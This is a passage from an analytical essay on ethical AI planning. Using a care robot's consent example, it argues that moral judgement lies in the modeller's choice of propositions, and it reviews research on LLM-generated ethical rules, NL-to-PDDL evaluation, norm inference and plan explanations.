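| Ann works every night | covered, ann nights |
| Ben works every night | covered, ben nights |
| They share the nights | covered, ann nights, ben nights |

If both accept all three propositions, the test permits all three plans. Ann can end up with every shift this week and every week after, although sharing was possible and acceptable to both. The test cannot permit sharing without also permitting both one-sided plans, because the one-sided plans add nothing that sharing doesn't. A finer proposition, such as *ann every night*, would let Ann refuse the whole burden if it fell below her standard, but the plan would still pass if she could just about tolerate it.

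The result is worse if their standards differ. Suppose Ben has a high standard for rest and finds *ben nights* unacceptable, while Ann accepts both propositions. The only plan that passes has Ann, the less demanding of the two, working every night. Ben also has a reason to exaggerate, and Ann cannot check whether he really finds night work intolerable, because Wyner and colleagues assume that an agent's list of acceptable propositions is private.

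Mutual acceptability protects each agent from anything below its own minimum, so it is a reasonable necessary condition for cooperation. But fair cooperation also requires comparing Ann's burden with Ben's. The filter can't make this comparison, since it doesn't even compare one agent's ratings on two different values. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model, Ben could give weight to equality or to Ann's welfare, and he might then prefer to share. If he cares about neither, the requirement to share has to come from someone else, such as the ward's manager or the person who writes the model.

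## Where the propositions and ratings come from

In the night-shift example, the requirement to share the work had to come from outside the planner, as does everything else a planner uses to evaluate a plan. A modeller decides which propositions exist, which actions affect them and how good or bad each one is, and the planner computes what follows. Much of the moral judgement is therefore made before the planner runs.

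### A patient who has not agreed

The care robot's original vocabulary was *pain*, *locked*, *open*, *key* and *dosed*. Suppose one patient has asked for the painkiller and another has refused it. Both situations have the same description, {pain, locked, key}, so the planner receives the same problem twice and returns the same plan. Every moral test also gives the same verdict on both, because a test takes only the model and the plan as input. Changing the ratings of these five propositions does not help, because the two states are identical.

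Now add the proposition *consent*, which is true if the patient has agreed to the drug. On its own, this changes nothing. No action mentions *consent*, so it keeps its initial value by inertia and contributes the same moral utility to every state the robot can reach. The modeller also has to connect it to giving the drug, for example as a precondition:

give = ⟨{pain, open, consent}, {dosed}, {dosed}, {pain}⟩

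A modeler could instead add *refused* and require it to be false. STRIPS treats any proposition not listed in the state as false, so the two versions differ for patients who have said neither yes nor no.

| Patient | Original model | *consent* must be true | *refused* must be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| has agreed | drug | drug | drug |
| has refused | drug | no drug | no drug |
| nobody has asked her | drug | no drug | drug |
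| too confused to answer | drug | no drug | drug |

Requiring *consent* seems right for the patient nobody has asked, because the robot could ask her, but too strict for the confused patient, who would stay in pain. To treat both well, the modeller needs another proposition, such as *able to answer*. The modeller is then answering a moral question, when silence counts as agreement, in a precondition and without using any ratings.

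The obvious way to let the robot ask is also a trap:

ask = ⟨{pain}, ∅, {consent}, ∅⟩

A classical action has only one outcome, so in the model every patient agrees as soon as the robot asks. The planner would include the question as a formality and then plan to give the drug. A better model would treat asking as a sensing action and make the rest of the plan depend on the answer.

A precondition also prevents the planner from weighing consent against anything else. To make weighing possible, the modeller can replace the precondition with a conditional effect that makes *forced* true if the robot gives the drug without consent. Suppose *pain* has a moral utility of −10 and the robot can lock the cabinet afterwards. If *forced* has −4, the utilitarian test requires the robot to medicate a patient who has refused. If it has −15, the test requires the robot to leave her in pain. The planner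 cannot determine which value to use.

Including every fact about the ward would not solve the problem, because each new proposition doubles the number of possible states. The modeller has to know what is morally relevant in order to keep consent and leave out the colour of the curtains. A list of propositions can even express a value that the model does not explicitly represent. Morgan and Wyner describe a school admissions model designed to promote equality. It has propositions for whether a pupil has passed a grade threshold or has a disability, but no representation of equality.

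### Rules written by a language model

Writing ethical rules by hand for every setting is slow. *Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2026) uses a language model for part of this work. The model turns general principles, such as privacy and beneficence (doing good to others), into rules for a particular situation. The same principle can support different rules. In an example from the paper, beneficence may justify a self-driving car taking an unauthorised shortcut if a passenger urgently needs medical care, but on a leisure trip it may be better to follow the traffic rules and avoid the risk.

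Their Principles2Plan system puts a person in charge of the process. The user works through three steps before a planner receives the rules as action costs:

1. The user uploads the PDDL domain and problem files, describes the initial state and any assumptions, names the principles and selects a language model. Ready-made examples cover autonomous vehicles, elderly care, and firefighting and rescue.
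2. The language model writes rules in ordinary language, each with ethical features such as dishonesty, and explains why it wrote them. The user adds, removes or changes rules and rates the significance of each feature.
3. The language model translates the rules into PDDL-Ethical, and the user checks this code against the rules.

The domain file is written first, so the propositions already exist when the language model starts writing. Suppose a nurse uploads the care robot's original files and names autonomy as a principle. The language model may well propose a rule against medicating patients without their consent. But the files contain no fact about consent, so the rule can penalize giving the drug either for every patient or for none. Someone has to notice the omission and change the files.

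The system assumes a basic knowledge of planning and PDDL, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that many of the people they want to reach are unlikely to have it. A nurse can see that a rule in English ignores consent, but might not be able to check whether the code does.

The three researchers tested the rule-writing method on nine scenarios in three domains, using the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The rules had an average Sentence-BERT similarity of 0.82, and code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits". The researchers describe the results as promising but "not exceptional". The model dates from early 2025, so a current one would probably write better code.

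Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A score near 1 means that two sentences, here presumably a generated rule and a reference rule, are very similar. Similarity is a poor test of moral rules, because a single "not" can reverse a rule without changing its score much. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine newer models of this general type gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave them equal scores. The scores for the negation ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives another example, in which two nearly identical sentences scored 0.96 and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

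A rule that a robot *may* medicate patients without consent could score higher than 0.82 when compared with a rule that it may not, so a score of 0.82 doesn't show that the generated rules had the right meaning. It isn't evidence that any of them were reversed, either. Neither figure directly measures whether an important rule was missing or whether the resulting plans were morally better.

### Working code with the wrong meaning

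In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between code that works and code that describes the intended task. They gave a language model a task in English and a PDDL domain, and had it write the problem file. Their system accepted a file only if it was valid PDDL, it fitted the domain, it led to a valid plan, and a language model acting as critic judged it faithful to the description. If a file failed, the language model had up to two chances to repair it.

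Rosa and colleagues then compared the results with reference files. On the Planetarium benchmark, with one worked example in the prompt, the system accepted 58.3% of the files, but only 41.7% of the files matched the reference. On tasks involving time or numerical quantities, it accepted 73.3%, but only 6.7% matched. These experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, but runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern.

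A file that differs from the reference can still be correct, so the gap overstates the number of errors. Rosa and colleagues therefore checked 24 files by hand against the English descriptions. The critic matched their judgments on 13, little better than chance. It accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) identifies a circularity behind such results. A program can check the meaning of a translation only by comparing it with a correct formal model, which is what the user was trying to obtain. Better language models will make fewer errors, but they do not remove this circularity. Moral rules are harder still, because people may disagree about what the correct model is. These tests used tasks like stacking blocks, and the domain file already contained the right propositions.

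The survey also suggests a partial remedy, in which a program searches for a case where two translations of the same requirement give different results. For the rule about consent, one translation might require *consent* to be true, while the other only requires *refused* to be false. The search would find the case of a patient nobody has asked. A nurse who cannot read PDDL could easily decide what should happen in that case.

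### Cases, laws and robot logs

Other researchers look for the missing material in existing records. ProEthica (Rauch and Weber, 2026) uses a language model to extract nine kinds of component from cases in professional ethics, including states, actions, events and obligations. Formal definitions restrict what the language model may put in each category. The system is meant to help ethics committees compare cases, but a planner needs much the same components. Past cases are a promising source of propositions that a modeller might forget. For example, consent is likely to come up in a dispute about medication.

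Laws have more authority than a programmer's own list of norms, but they are often abstract. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) translates legal rules into constraints on a robot's movements and finds that one legal conclusion can correspond to many constraints. For example, a duty to keep a safe distance from pedestrians does not specify the distance in centimetres, so somebody still has to choose it.

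*EvoPlan* (2026) instead infers norms from the logs of earlier robot operations. A robot told only to drive to the cafeteria might run a red light. If robots in the logs stopped at red lights, the system can infer that stopping is a norm. But nobody has labelled violations in these logs, so the system could mistake a widespread bad habit for a norm. If earlier care robots never asked for consent, their logs would contain no sign that they should have.

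### Explaining a verdict

Explanations could help users notice mistakes in the propositions and ratings. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lists the facts behind a verdict. If the deontological test rejects a plan with two bad actions, the system can name just one as the reason, since either is enough to make the plan impermissible. It can also name both, which tells the user that the robot would have to avoid both.

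Users can also ask contrastive questions of the form "Why A rather than B?" The system then searches for a plan that includes B and satisfies the chosen ethical principle. If there is none, it drops the principle and finds any plan that includes B. It then compares the reasons for the verdicts on the two plans.

To find plans that satisfy do-no-harm, Krarup and colleagues use a simpler definition of causing harm than the one based on skipped actions. A plan causes a harmful fact p if p is true at the end and some action in the plan had p as an effect. For each such p, they add a proposition *produced-p*. Actions that make p true also make *produced-p* true, and actions that make p false make it false again. The goal then requires at least one of p and *produced-p* to be false, and an ordinary planner can search for plans that meet it.

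This definition makes the explanation depend on the encoding. In their version of the switch case, the one person's death is a direct effect of pulling the lever, so the system explains that the bystander caused it. If the trolley killed the person in a separate event, as in Lindner and colleagues' earlier encoding, the death would not be an effect of any action, so the bystander would not have caused it.

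Krarup and colleagues tested their explanations in an online study with 300 participants, excluding those who took less than 3 or more than 30 minutes. Each participant read the switch case and a robot's verdict on it. The verdict came with a deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm explanation, in either a contrastive or a non-contrastive form, which made six groups. Participants then read the footbridge case and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts, such as that pushing the man is ethical. (The paper reports 245 participants in the analysis, but the six groups add up to 242, which also fits the published statistics.)

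The explanations affected the predictions (p < 0.0001). People thought the robot more likely to approve of the push if they had read the utilitarian explanation than if they had read either of the others. They were not just copying the robot's first verdict, because the robot judged pulling the lever permissible in both the utilitarian and deontological explanations. The contrastive explanations generally had a larger effect than the non-contrastive ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

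Every group read an explanation, so the study only compares explanations with each other, not with having none. The deontological groups read that pulling a lever "is not inherently bad", which doesn't indicate how the robot rates pushing someone. Participants who expected the robot to reject the push had to supply that rating themselves. They were right because the robot's rating matched the common view. If the modeller had given *push* a utility of 0, the same explanation would have misled them.

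Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared giving people explanations with giving them none. BDI agents choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. In the main example, an agent fetches its staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it did so contains six reasons, while a contrastive explanation of why it didn't use a colleague's card instead contains only two. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive explanations and trusted the system more after reading them. But explanations in general had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. The study did not concern ethical planners, but it is a reason not to assume that explaining a plan always helps.

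Even an accurate explanation covers only what is in the model. If the model has no proposition for consent, the care robot can truthfully explain that its plan ended the patient's pain and caused no harm that the model includes. A patient who had refused the drug would not learn from this explanation why her refusal made no difference.

### The state of the evidence

Morgan and Wyner's review is the broadest assessment of models that reason with values. They selected 57 articles from 399 candidates in three databases and two workshops. Their search terms were "value-based reasoning" and "value-based argumentation", so many of the articles are about arguments rather than plans. Sixteen came from the Value Engineering in AI workshop, where Morgan and Wyner presented the review in 2025.

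Morgan and Wyner found that the most common limitation was complexity. An agent that has to compare many possible changes against many values may not finish in time to act. This matters less, they add, if researchers only want to explore how a form of reasoning works. That is a reasonable defence of a small model, but the model's success is then not evidence that a robot could use it on a ward.

The second most common problem was generalisability. Researchers often present an abstract framework, illustrate it with an example and leave the question of whether it is useful in realistic settings for later work. Planning research has the same weakness. Wyner and colleagues demonstrated their program on four propositions, and Benninger tested his planner on four small puzzles. Morgan and Wyner recommend building realistic dilemmas and data that researchers could use to compare methods.

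A third problem was the unclear connection between values and goals, which Morgan and Wyner began to address in their 2026 paper on moral conflict. But the review assumes the people concerned have already decided on the values, and covers only how to build them into a machine. Even with better answers to the review's questions, the care robot would still have no proposition for consent.

Defenders of explicit models argue that people can inspect them. Morgan and Wyner point out that decisions made with a well-defined formal model are easier to trace and explain than behaviour learned from data. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) recommends keeping the ethical theory separate from the task, instead of combining them in a single objective. A reviewer can then examine the theory on its own. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) extends the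 argument to plans that a language model writes, as long as a program checks them against explicit constraints before the robot acts.

A hospital can read the rating of *forced*, object to it and change it, and a program can confirm that no plan breaks a stated rule. Missing propositions are harder to find because they aren't written down. One way to find them would be to collect pairs of cases that people judge differently, such as a patient who asked for the drug and one who refused it, and check whether the model describes the two cases differently. If it doesn't, either the model lacks a relevant proposition or people are reacting to something that should not matter, such as a patient's accent. Nurses and patients could supply these pairs without knowing PDDL or agreeing on any ratings.
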